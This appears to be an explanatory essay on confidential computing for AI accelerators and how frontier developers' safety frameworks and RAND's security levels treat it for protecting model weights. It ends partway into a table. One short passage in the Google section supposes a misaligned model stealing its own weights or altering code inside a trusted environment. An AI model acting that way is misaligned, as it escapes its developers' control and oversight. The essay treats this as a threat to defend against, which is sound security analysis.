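# Confidential computing on AI accelerators: its place in frontier developers' safety frameworks and in the protection of model weights

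## What confidential computing protects when a model runs

Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that protect data while a processor is working on it. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) describes its use by banks looking for fraud across records that privacy rules forbid them to share, and by hospitals pooling patient data for research. For companies that train advanced AI models, the data most worth protecting is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer and remove its safeguards. Theft is also financially attractive because training a model costs far more than running it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than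 half a cent of computing to run a model for a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

Security engineers describe data as being at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use in a processor's working memory. Encryption works well for the first two. A developer can store a model's weights as ciphertext and send them over an encrypted connection, and a thief who copies the files cannot read them. Weights in use are harder to protect because the chip needs their actual values. A typical layer of a neural network takes a list of input numbers *x* and computes *Wx*, where *W* is a matrix of weights. Each output is a sum of products, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, which would be meaningless if ordinary ciphertext replaced the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assumes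 that inference (running a trained model) requires full access to the decrypted weights. A deployed model also keeps its weights loaded between requests, so they are exposed for as long as the service runs.

### Who can read a server's memory

On an ordinary server, several parties can read that memory. The operating system can inspect any program on the machine. In a cloud data centre, a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server among several virtual machines, runs beneath the operating system and can read the memory of every virtual machine. The cloud provider's administrators have tools that give them similar access. An attacker who compromises any of these layers gains the same access. Someone with physical access to the machine can also, for example, probe the wires between processor and memory.

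Confidential computing shortens this list by moving the work into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software firms, uses the term only for computation inside a TEE that is both "hardware-based" and "attested" (*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, 2022). The protection has to be in hardware, the lowest layer, because whoever controls a lower layer of a computer can bypass protections in the layers above it.

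Inside the TEE, the program works on unencrypted data. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the main memory chips, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. A hypervisor that tries to read that memory gets ciphertext or is blocked by the hardware. Some TEEs hold a single program, while others hold an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). A CVM is convenient because developers can move existing software into it whole, but the TEE then also contains the guest operating system and any bugs it has.

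That trade-off concerns the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For a CVM, it includes the processor, its firmware and everything inside the virtual machine. It no longer includes the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the provider's staff.

### How a distant party checks a TEE

These protections only help an owner who can tell a real TEE from an imitation. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what is running, lets the owner tell the difference. Suppose a model owner wants to send one secret, such as a short password, to a program on a rented server abroad. The owner trusts the chip's manufacturer but nobody at the data centre. The exchange below simplifies the procedures set out by the Confidential Computing Consortium and by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

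1. The server loads the program into a TEE. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. This fingerprint is the measurement.
2. The program creates a fresh pair of keys inside the TEE: a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message, and a private key that opens such messages and never leaves.
3. The owner sends a random number, the challenge.
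4. The hardware puts the measurement, its firmware version, the challenge and the public key into one report and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
5. The owner checks the signature, confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked the chip's key, looks for the challenge, and compares the measurement with the value for the approved program.
6. If everything matches, the owner encrypts the secret with the public key in the report and sends it. Only the program in the TEE can open it.

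If a dishonest administrator swaps in a program that prints the secret, the measurement changes and the owner refuses to release the secret. Replaying an old genuine report fails because it contains the wrong challenge. If the administrator forwards a genuine report but substitutes another public key, the signature check fails. The remaining attacks are stealing the signing key, defeating the isolation, and exploiting a bug in the approved program.

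The signing key and the fixed circuitry and code that take the first measurement form the root of trust. Nothing beneath them can check them, so the owner has to trust that the manufacturer made them soundly. An attestation is evidence of the machine's state only at the moment the hardware signed it. When researchers find a flaw in the trusted computing base, the manufacturer issues new firmware, later attestations show the new version, and owners can reject machines that still run the old one.

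### What the technique promises

A TEE offers some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data inside it, alter that data, or alter the running code. Confidentiality matters most for preventing weight theft, but it depends on code integrity, since an attacker who could rewrite the program could make it copy the weights out. A TEE does not normally keep the code itself secret because, as ANSSI notes, the processor needs the program in unencrypted form to start it. This poses little risk to the weights, which count as data and can be loaded after the program has been checked, but developers should not put secrets in the program's files.

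Confidential computing does not guarantee availability. The operator can always switch the server off, and the Confidential Computing Consortium places denial-of-service attacks out of scope. A developer worried about theft can accept this, because shutting down the server does not expose the model's weights.

Confidential computing also doesn't stop approved code from leaking the weights. Attestation lets the owner verify which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. If the program has a logging feature that writes decrypted weights to an outside disk, the weights leak even though every check passes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require that the program do nothing with the weights beyond what inference strictly needs, and that the parties be able to audit its source code. Even if the code is safe, an attacker who collects enough of the model's answers can use them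 to train an imitation. An attacker could also steal the weights from a forgotten backup elsewhere in the company.

The protection that confidential computing offers also depends on how strong the attacker is. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make access to a TEE no longer "economically or logically viable" for whoever runs the machine, and concedes that nation states may judge viability differently. It expects TEEs to resist simple physical attacks, such as plugging a hostile device into a port, but not long, invasive work on the chip with an electron microscope or tampering during the chip's manufacture. These exclusions may be tolerable for a bank's customer records, but they matter more for model weights that an intelligence service might want.

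### From the CPU to the GPU

Commercial TEEs began on the CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs a server's operating system. Arm introduced TrustZone in 2004, Intel introduced SGX in 2015, and AMD introduced SEV in 2017. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines, arrived in the early 2020s and are now common in the large clouds.

A large language model, however, does its heavy arithmetic on an accelerator, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). This is a separate chip, usually with its own memory, and the CPU sends it work over a connecting bus. After a CVM has passed attestation and decrypted the weights, it must copy them to the GPU to use them. An ordinary GPU cannot compute on the CPU's ciphertext, so the weights cross the bus unencrypted. They remain unencrypted in GPU memory, where they spend nearly all their time in use and where the CPU's TEE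 does not protect them. An attacker who controls the host can try to read them there, or use the GPU's debugging functions, such as memory dumps.

Encrypting the bus alone does not close the gap. *SoK*, a survey of 51 accelerator TEE designs by Wang, Huang and colleagues, lists what a design must secure: the inputs and outputs, the model parameters, the task's code, the page tables that map its memory, and the hardware state of both CPU and accelerator. The protection must hold while the host prepares a task, while the accelerator runs it, and while the system shuts it down.

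Wang and colleagues date the first formal study of accelerator TEEs to 2018, fourteen years after TrustZone. That study, Graviton, put control of the TEE in the GPU's own command processor. In 2019, HIX instead extended Intel's SGX on the CPU to cover the path to the GPU. Of the 51 designs, 41 have appeared since 2022. Most of the 51 are still tied to one kind of accelerator, and 42 rely in some way on a CPU TEE, whose weaknesses they inherit.

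NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with confidential computing. According to elsiejang1, the company began its research around 2019 because a single customer had asked for it. NVIDIA opened early access in July 2023 and made the feature generally available in 2024, with version 12.4 of its CUDA programming platform. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode (GPU-CC) works with a CVM on the CPU to form one protected area. The general release covered only a single GPU assigned to a virtual machine, which limited its use for frontier models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a terabyte of weights needs at least thirteen.

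### Why homomorphic encryption is not yet a substitute

Fully homomorphic encryption could in principle avoid decryption altogether. Adding or multiplying its ciphertexts also adds or multiplies the numbers they encrypt, so a server can compute on data it cannot read and return an encrypted result. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the method too immature for AI inference at the required scale and speed.

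Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) has improved since, but the judgement still holds. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 366.4 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens on one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same task with its own system, and 25.3 seconds on eight H100s. These times don't include generating the answer.

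By a rough calculation, encryption slows the work by a factor of thousands, even allowing generously for real-world inefficiency. Llama-3-8B has eight billion weights, or 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second. One pass over the unencrypted weights therefore takes around five milliseconds, and a prompt this short needs little more than one pass. The largest models in mid-2025 were much bigger than Llama-3-8B, with hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

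Speed aside, these homomorphic encryption systems don't address a developer's concern about weight theft, because they hide the user's prompt from the server rather than the weights. In Fan and colleagues' system, the server holds the weights in plaintext, and the threat model explicitly excludes protecting them. Encrypting the weights as well would turn the multiplications in the model's linear layers into products of two ciphertexts, which need extra processing, and someone with the decryption key would have to decrypt every answer. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't by itself show that the server performed the right computation, whereas a TEE offers attestation.

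There is also some new doubt about the mathematics behind homomorphic encryption. Both systems use a scheme called CKKS, which relies on the difficulty of a problem called Ring-LWE, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that attacks some versions of that problem. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) examined the consequences for US encryption standards built on related problems and found the attack far beyond practical reach. The attack requires a large quantum computer, and Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. The result is a reason for long-term caution, but the obstacle today is still the amount of computation that homomorphic encryption requires.

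### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a model needs depends on who wants to steal it. RAND's 2024 report, based on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, provides the common vocabulary for discussing this. It catalogues 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, supply-chain tampering and armed break-ins. It also sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level (SL) for defending against each.

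| Level | Attacker | What a system at this level can likely stop |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attempts |
| SL2 | OC2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who invest moderate effort |
| SL3 | OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
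| SL5 | OC5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND uses weaker wording for SL5, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. In 2024, it considered that level out of reach.

Each level is defined by the class of attacker it defeats. Its benchmark is a separate list of the measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for doing so. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that has put every SL4 measure in place has therefore met RAND's estimate of the minimum, but may or may not be able to keep out an intelligence agency.

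RAND's benchmarks include confidential computing starting at SL4, "when available" and with conditions on physical protection, keys and audited code. It was one of two subjects on which RAND found overwhelming agreement among the experts, who saw it as a major and feasible improvement, although RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024. It addresses only some of the 38 attack vectors, most directly those that end with someone reading a running server's memory, and RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the same scheme to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, with 44 attack vectors. Hardware cannot protect some of these secrets, because a person can reveal them in a short conversation.

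## What frontier developers' safety frameworks say about it

RAND can only recommend that developers use confidential computing. A developer would naturally commit to using it in a safety framework, the published policy that links dangerous capabilities in its models to the safeguards it will apply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each raised confidential computing, or something close to it, in public documents since 2024, but only as a possibility or a subject for research. None of those statements commits a company to using it.

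The wording varies enough that it helps to sort the statements into five kinds:

- In a binding commitment, the developer promises to run its models under confidential computing, with no condition attached.
- In a conditional commitment, it promises to do so once something specified happens, such as a model reaching a capability threshold.
- An example of a possible measure appears in a list of things the developer may use.
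- A research goal is something the developer wants to build or study.
- Where there is no mention, the question stays open. Security teams use many controls that their companies never publish, so silence is weak evidence that a developer does without the technique.

### OpenAI: a request for better hardware

The earliest of these statements is OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, published on 3 May 2024. OpenAI argued that protecting advanced AI "will require an evolution in infrastructure security" and proposed six measures to add to existing controls. Trusted computing for AI accelerators came first on the list, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*.

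OpenAI hoped that accelerators would be cryptographically verifiable, so that a developer could refuse to send weights to a counterfeit or altered chip. It also hoped that weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded, which would protect them on the bus between CPU and accelerator. These properties alone don't keep the host out of the accelerator's memory after loading, so the chip also needs the isolation of a trusted execution environment (TEE).

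The measure was a research goal that depended on new encryption and hardware security technologies. OpenAI was calling for these technologies rather than describing protections it already had. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode was only just leaving early access at the time. A month later, OpenAI's separate post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) outlined the security architecture of the company's own training supercomputers.

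OpenAI still appears to be interested in confidential computing on accelerators. Its hardware chief, Richard Ho, has called for "secure execution paths in CPUs and accelerators", along with kill switches built into AI clusters and telemetry to detect abnormal behaviour, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. OpenAI has also advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to align new hardware with the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements", which suggests that it has internal requirements of this sort. The advertisement doesn't specify those requirements or show whether any model in service meets them.

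OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, can affect where a model runs. In a document on security for deployments in other countries, OpenAI acknowledges that some advanced models may pose risks under the framework that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments". Hardware protection could plausibly affect whether an environment is acceptable, but this passage doesn't tie the decision to any particular technology. Readers would need a later statement about a named model before treating the 2024 proposal as a description of OpenAI's practice.

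### Google: confidential TPUs, then security levels

Later in May 2024, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, went further by naming a specific kind of chip in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The framework centered on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose heightened risk without extra safeguards. At one such level, a model could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats.

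Alongside these thresholds, Google set out five levels of security for model weights. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice. Level 1 restricted access to the most valuable models and separated development models from those in production. Level 2 barred people outside the core research team from accessing the weights on their own authority, unless they had an exception for business need. Level 3 required those who still had such access to use hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging.

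At level 4, people would generally have no access to the weights, even with a colleague's approval. Google expected "confidential-compute hardware" and hardened software to make vulnerabilities difficult to find and exploit, even for well-funded attackers. The measures it listed were a minimal trusted computing base, "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities", and dedicated groups of machines for training and serving high-value models. A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is Google's own accelerator.

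That is the most specific of the three companies' statements, but it is only an example of a possible measure. Google introduced the table as security measures that "may be applied" and left matching security levels to capability levels for future work. If a model reached a threshold before appropriate mitigations were ready, Google said it would pause further development or deployment, or add other protocols such as more precise evaluations. But because Google had not decided which security level was appropriate for which capability, no model could trigger a requirement for confidential TPUs.

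Google equated its level 4 with roughly SL5 on RAND's scale, citing an earlier RAND working paper. RAND's full report recommends confidential computing from SL4 onwards, so a developer following RAND's list would have to adopt it one level sooner than one following Google's.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, no longer contains the earlier reference to TPUs, and its security provisions do not mention confidential computing. Google now uses RAND's numbering and adds its own level, "Security Level 2+".

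Google's new Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. Its examples, none of which involves the accelerator, include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks for staff with sensitive access, isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs, and round-the-clock incident response. RAND assigns insiders and cybercrime syndicates to SL3, so Level 2+ covers some of SL3's attackers but is not presented as meeting all of SL3.

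Google recommends a minimum level of security for each of its critical capability levels:

| Capability reached | Recommended level | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2+ | The people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal weights as well as an OC3 group could |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation would limit the harm, and stronger security would slow innovation |
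| Large-scale harmful manipulation | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society has other defences |
| Substantial acceleration of AI development | 3 | A thief could progress faster to more powerful models, though the weights are only part of what produces the acceleration |
| Full automation of AI research teams' work | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far greater capabilities |

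The bottom row does not commit Google to confidential computing, although RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes it. Google explains in a footnote that it adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its list of concrete measures. For level 4, Google suggests isolating the weights, improving data-centre security, hardening infrastructure and reducing the attack surface. Confidential computing would serve several of those purposes, but so would an isolated network in a guarded building, so Google could reasonably say that it had met its own level 4 without using confidential computing on any TPU.

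The recommended levels also leave Google considerable discretion. It can go ahead with a model secured below the recommended level if it judges the security adequate for other reasons, such as matching what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google says that the field as a whole must adopt level 4 in particular.

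None of this shows that Google has given up on confidential TPUs. The company notes that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum, and its hardware could have more of these technologies even though the framework lists fewer. But readers can no longer pick a feature from the framework and ask Google about it, as they could in 2024, because the 2026 version gives only a security level.

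Google also considers the possibility that the model itself might steal its weights, but acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale for that case. Confidential computing would help if a misaligned model gained administrator access to the host, because the hardware blocks all host administrators from reading the TEE's memory. A model that could alter the approved program inside the TEE would be harder to stop.

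### Anthropic: from required controls to arguments

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version paired capability levels with required mitigations called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. Under that commitment, failing to meet a requirement for confidential computing could have led to a pause.

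In version 2.0 of its safety framework, published in October 2024, Anthropic made the security requirements for ASL-3, the level it was then preparing for, "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". At the same time it published a non-binding list of the controls it planned to use, which remains on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). The list has 17 headings, from software inventories to sweeps for listening devices, and includes fake model weights as bait for intruders, but it does not mention confidential computing.

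Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls the company had added. Staff who need the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires. Company devices run only approved software. Anthropic also tightened its review of code changes and began limiting how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights.

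Anthropic considers the limit on outgoing data its most unusual control. The limit gives weights some protection without confidential hardware by slowing their transfer out of the network. Copying a terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second but more than nine days at ten megabits per second, which gives defenders much longer to notice. The limit works however the attacker obtained the weights, but it doesn't stop a compromised host from reading them or a person from carrying a disk out of the building.

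The ASL-3 report does not include confidential computing among its measures, which is unsurprising given the attackers Anthropic had in mind. ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state-sponsored groups using broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. RAND first asks for confidential computing at SL4, where leading state-backed groups come into scope.

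The omission matters more where Claude runs on another company's machines. Anthropic counts attacks on its cloud providers among the threats to ASL-3 models and requires partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review, logical separation, audit logs and protection against insiders. These controls are largely rules for how the provider's staff and systems behave, and a TEE would make Anthropic less dependent on the provider following them. In June 2025, a month after the ASL-3 report, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference, but the design paper does not place any obligation on Anthropic.

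Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, giving greater transparency and accountability among its reasons (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit the company to carrying out the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, keeps that division and does not mention confidential computing.

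RAND's SL4 does appear in version 3.4, as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic thinks security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would likely be necessary for a model that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for a model that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. For the second kind of model, Anthropic's own plan is to pursue ambitious security research and monitor its internal AI development comprehensively.

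The recommendation could apply soon. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the new policy requires, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that AI could automate such teams' work as soon as early 2027. If both that timeline and RAND's minimum list for SL4 are right, the industry may need the hardware protection before any of these three companies has publicly promised it.

Version 3.4 also contains a commitment that could indirectly apply to confidential computing. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's protections are significantly better than its own, at an effort or cost that Anthropic could match, it will "make a significant effort to meet or exceed" that standard. For example, if Google announced that it served its best model only on confidential TPUs and published convincing evidence, Anthropic would have to consider whether it could do the same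 at similar cost. Anthropic judges whether the conditions are met, and the commitment does not delay the release of a model.

### The moonshot that Anthropic did not choose

Confidential computing appears in one Anthropic planning document. The first Roadmap, dated 19 February 2026, included a goal to launch one to three "moonshot" security projects, meaning ambitious and possibly unconventional research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the list of seven candidates. One was a study of whether "full adoption of confidential compute during the entire lifecycle of model R&D" was feasible.

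Extending the protection to the whole lifecycle would have affected how researchers work every day, as well as which chips the company buys. Serving a finished model means running much the same program for weeks, so its measurement stays stable, but researchers developing a model constantly change their code, which changes the measurement. Anthropic proposed only to analyse the idea, so this was a tentative research goal.

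By 2 April 2026 the company had chosen two other projects instead of confidential computing, and it gives no reason for this in its archive of goals.

The first project was a small-scale trial of extreme security, with isolated networks and tightly limited remote connections. By May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the deadline for the first phase to September. On 19 October, however, it reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it had put off the physical security controls. It planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon.

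The second project was "provable inference", which Anthropic now calls inference verification. The aim is to show that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, so that an attacker could not secretly replace or modify the model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems, and now signs all its internal token traffic. The signatures have revealed one integrity fault, which the company describes as extremely rare and benign.

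Neither project replaces confidential computing. An isolated network removes routes for taking stolen weights out, but an administrator inside it may still be able to read a server's memory. Inference verification detects tampering but would miss a thief who copies the weights, because copying does not change the model's outputs. A developer defending against intelligence agencies would probably want all three.

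Confidential computing may yet enter Anthropic's plans through two newer goals, data-centre physical security and platform security. The company added them on 19 October 2026, with a target date of 1 July 2027 for achieving "a strong majority" of its planned improvements. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and runs more bare-metal deployments, in which it uses whole servers without a cloud provider's hypervisor. Because those deployments have no provider hypervisor that could read the memory, confidential computing would mainly protect against people with physical access, compromised host software and Anthropic's own administrators.

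Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which describe the protections in place for its models. The first, from February 2026, has an appendix on model weight security with a section on notable controls, and the August edition has a similar appendix. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks was the main reason for changes throughout the August report, including in the weight-security appendix. The Risk Reports are a better starting point than the policy for assessing Anthropic's present defences, because the policy is mostly about future models.

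### The statements side by side

| Developer and document | Date | Wording on confidential computing | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, infrastructure proposal | May 2024 | Trusted computing for AI accelerators, first of six measures | Research goal |
| Google, framework version 1.0 | May 2024 | "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" at the highest security level | Example of a possible measure |
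| Anthropic, planned ASL-3 controls | October 2024 | None among 17 headings | No mention |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 report | May 2025 | None among the controls described | No mention |
| Anthropic, first Roadmap | February 2026 | Feasibility study of "full adoption", as one of seven candidates | Research goal, not selected |
| Google, framework version 3.1 | April 2026 | None in the security provisions, which set levels by goal | No mention |
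| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 | July 2026 | None; SL4 recommended for the industry | No mention |

Google's and Anthropic's frameworks both became less specific about technology over these two years, even as the hardware improved. Their reasons are worth considering, because a vaguer framework can result from either evasion or sound engineering judgement.

### Should a framework name the technology?

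The main argument for stating goals rather than specific controls is that technologies change faster than policies. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that it found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Google expects the measures behind each of its security levels to "evolve substantially". The history of GPU-CC supports this argument. In mid-2024 it worked on only one GPU at a time, while a developer's largest model needed many. A developer that had promised then to serve that model under confidential computing would have had to break the promise, delay the model or build something of its own.

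A developer that commits to using a named technology could also meet that commitment yet gain little security. For example, it could switch on confidential computing and still give a compromised administrator the decryption key. RAND warned, in a passage that Google quotes, that its benchmarks are neither "a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

Secrecy is a weaker reason. Anthropic redacts its public Roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. That makes sense for network layouts, alarm thresholds and unresolved exceptions. There is less reason to hide that a company uses confidential computing, because the protection is supposed to rest on keys and hardware isolation, and manufacturers describe their designs publicly. Knowing the chip does help an attacker choose which published flaws to try, so the case for withholding exact firmware versions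 is stronger. Google evidently saw no great danger in naming confidential TPUs in 2024. Anthropic shares the unredacted Roadmap with every full-time employee, so it would be hard to keep the same information from an intelligence service that had recruited one of them.

A security goal is hard to check. A developer that says its security is roughly at SL4 is predicting that most operations by leading intelligence agencies would fail. Nobody outside the developer can test that, and an absence of known thefts proves little, because successful spies leave as few traces as possible. Version 3.4 asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic thezvi objects that Anthropic both promises the argument and decides whether it is good. thezvi also notes that the Roadmap's public goals are not commitments.

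A security standard can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's scope to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from weapons-related misuse came mainly from large numbers of people gaining unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) than through theft. That argument may be right, but someone who knew only that Anthropic had met ASL-3 would not have known that the standard had been narrowed.

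Confidential computing is unusual among security measures because it produces attestations that an outsider with the right reference values can verify. For measures such as background checks or a well-run incident team, an outsider has little more than the company's account. By leaving confidential computing out of their frameworks, developers give up one of the few protections for weights that they could demonstrate without revealing the weights.

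The choice between specifying security goals and naming technologies depends partly on timing. For a model two years away, it makes sense to specify the attacker and let engineers choose the defence. For a model already in service, the developer can describe the defence in use. It could usefully state that a named model's weights are decrypted only inside attested hardware, that this hardware includes both the CPU and the accelerator, and which deployments are exceptions. Anthropic could include such a statement in a Risk Report. Its policy requires it to keep its later practice in line with the protections it describes there, or to track and report noteworthy changes. If it wrote that Claude's weights run under confidential computing, it would have to report a decision to stop.

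## Setting the security requirement for the accelerator

The value of a public statement that a model's weights run under confidential computing depends on the requirement behind it. "Protect the weights" is too vague for an engineer to build to or an auditor to test. A usable requirement specifies what an attacker might do and how the hardware must respond. For example, if an administrator with full control of the host tries to read the accelerator's memory, the chip must block the read. RAND's 2024 report starts a list of such requirements for SL4 and SL5. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force published a draft standard that covers the accelerator in much more detail.

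### RAND's conditions for SL4

RAND sizes the SL4 attacker at about 100 experienced people working for a year with up to $10 million, backed by a state that can give them legal cover and intercept communications. A team like that can bribe a technician as well as hack a server. At security-critical points RAND therefore stops trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware, and it attaches three conditions to the use of a TEE:

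- **The TEE must protect against physical attacks.** This blocks someone inside the data centre from reading the weights by tapping the memory or its wiring, a kind of attack that researchers have since carried out on commercial TEEs.
- **The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there.** This blocks a thief who copies the encrypted weights from storage and then looks for the key on a key server, in a backup or on an administrator's laptop.
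- **The TEE must run only prespecified, audited and signed code, which outputs nothing but the model's response.** This blocks leaks through the approved program, such as a debugging feature that prints weights or a malicious update from an insider.

None of these is quite ready to go into a contract. RAND doesn't say how strong a physical attack the TEE must survive, so a buyer has to specify that. Attackers could range from a technician with a probe to a laboratory with an electron microscope.

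In the attestation exchange described earlier, the owner creates a secret and sends it to an approved TEE. If that secret is the weight key, a copy exists outside the TEE, and the design fails RAND's condition on the key as written. To meet the condition, the TEE would have to receive the weights over an encrypted channel and then re-encrypt them under its own key. Each machine would then hold a different key, and losing one when a machine broke would matter little if the owner could supply another copy of the weights. A design that releases one key to many machines from a key management service (KMS) meets only a weaker version of the condition and adds the KMS to the trusted computing base.

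In mid-2024 no GPU met the full set of requirements. Citing NVIDIA's 2023 documentation for the H100, RAND noted that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet protect against physical attacks, and called the technology nascent. That assessment applied to the first generation of GPU-CC, so a designer today needs to reassess the chips on sale. RAND also wanted a source-code audit of all hardware used at SL4, and singled out GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap.

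Even a perfect TEE would be only part of an SL4 system. RAND requires four independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the test if any layer fails. Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs, likewise presents confidential computing as one part of a system for securing weights.

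### A sealed device for SL5

For SL5, RAND recommends developing a machine-learning version of a hardware security module (HSM). RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. An ordinary HSM is a sealed device that holds a cryptographic key and uses it on request without revealing it. The authorities that vouch for websites' identities keep their most important keys in HSMs. RAND's version would hold the model weights and offer inference and fine-tuning, but no function for copying the weights out.

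At SL4, signed code prevents the weights from leaving. At SL5, the hardware must also prevent this, so that a flaw in the signed code alone would not let the weights out. The fine-tuning function needs its own restrictions, because someone who can choose any loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) can work out the weights from the answers they get back.

RAND also wants a tamperproof enclosure that conforms to "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic devices. The standard has only four levels, so nobody can test a device against that requirement as written. RAND adds that conformity might not be enough and advises developers to consult national security agencies. It leaves open how such devices would copy weights to one another or keep them synchronised across many GPUs, which a frontier model would need.

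### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The Task Force began work in March 2025, drawing on the expert network of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Its first draft standard is version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is meant to protect against RAND's OC5 adversary, an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is written mainly for a company that is close to fully automating AI research and might use its best model mostly in-house.

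The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. The Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. Accelerator security needs early planning because a chip maker must settle security features before it sends the design to the factory, so a developer that waits until the chip is on sale can use only the features it already has. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsing everything in the draft.

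Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls and the source of the codes below. A purchase contract for accelerators should list these features as functional requirements.

| Control | What the draft demands | Attack it answers |
|---|---|---|
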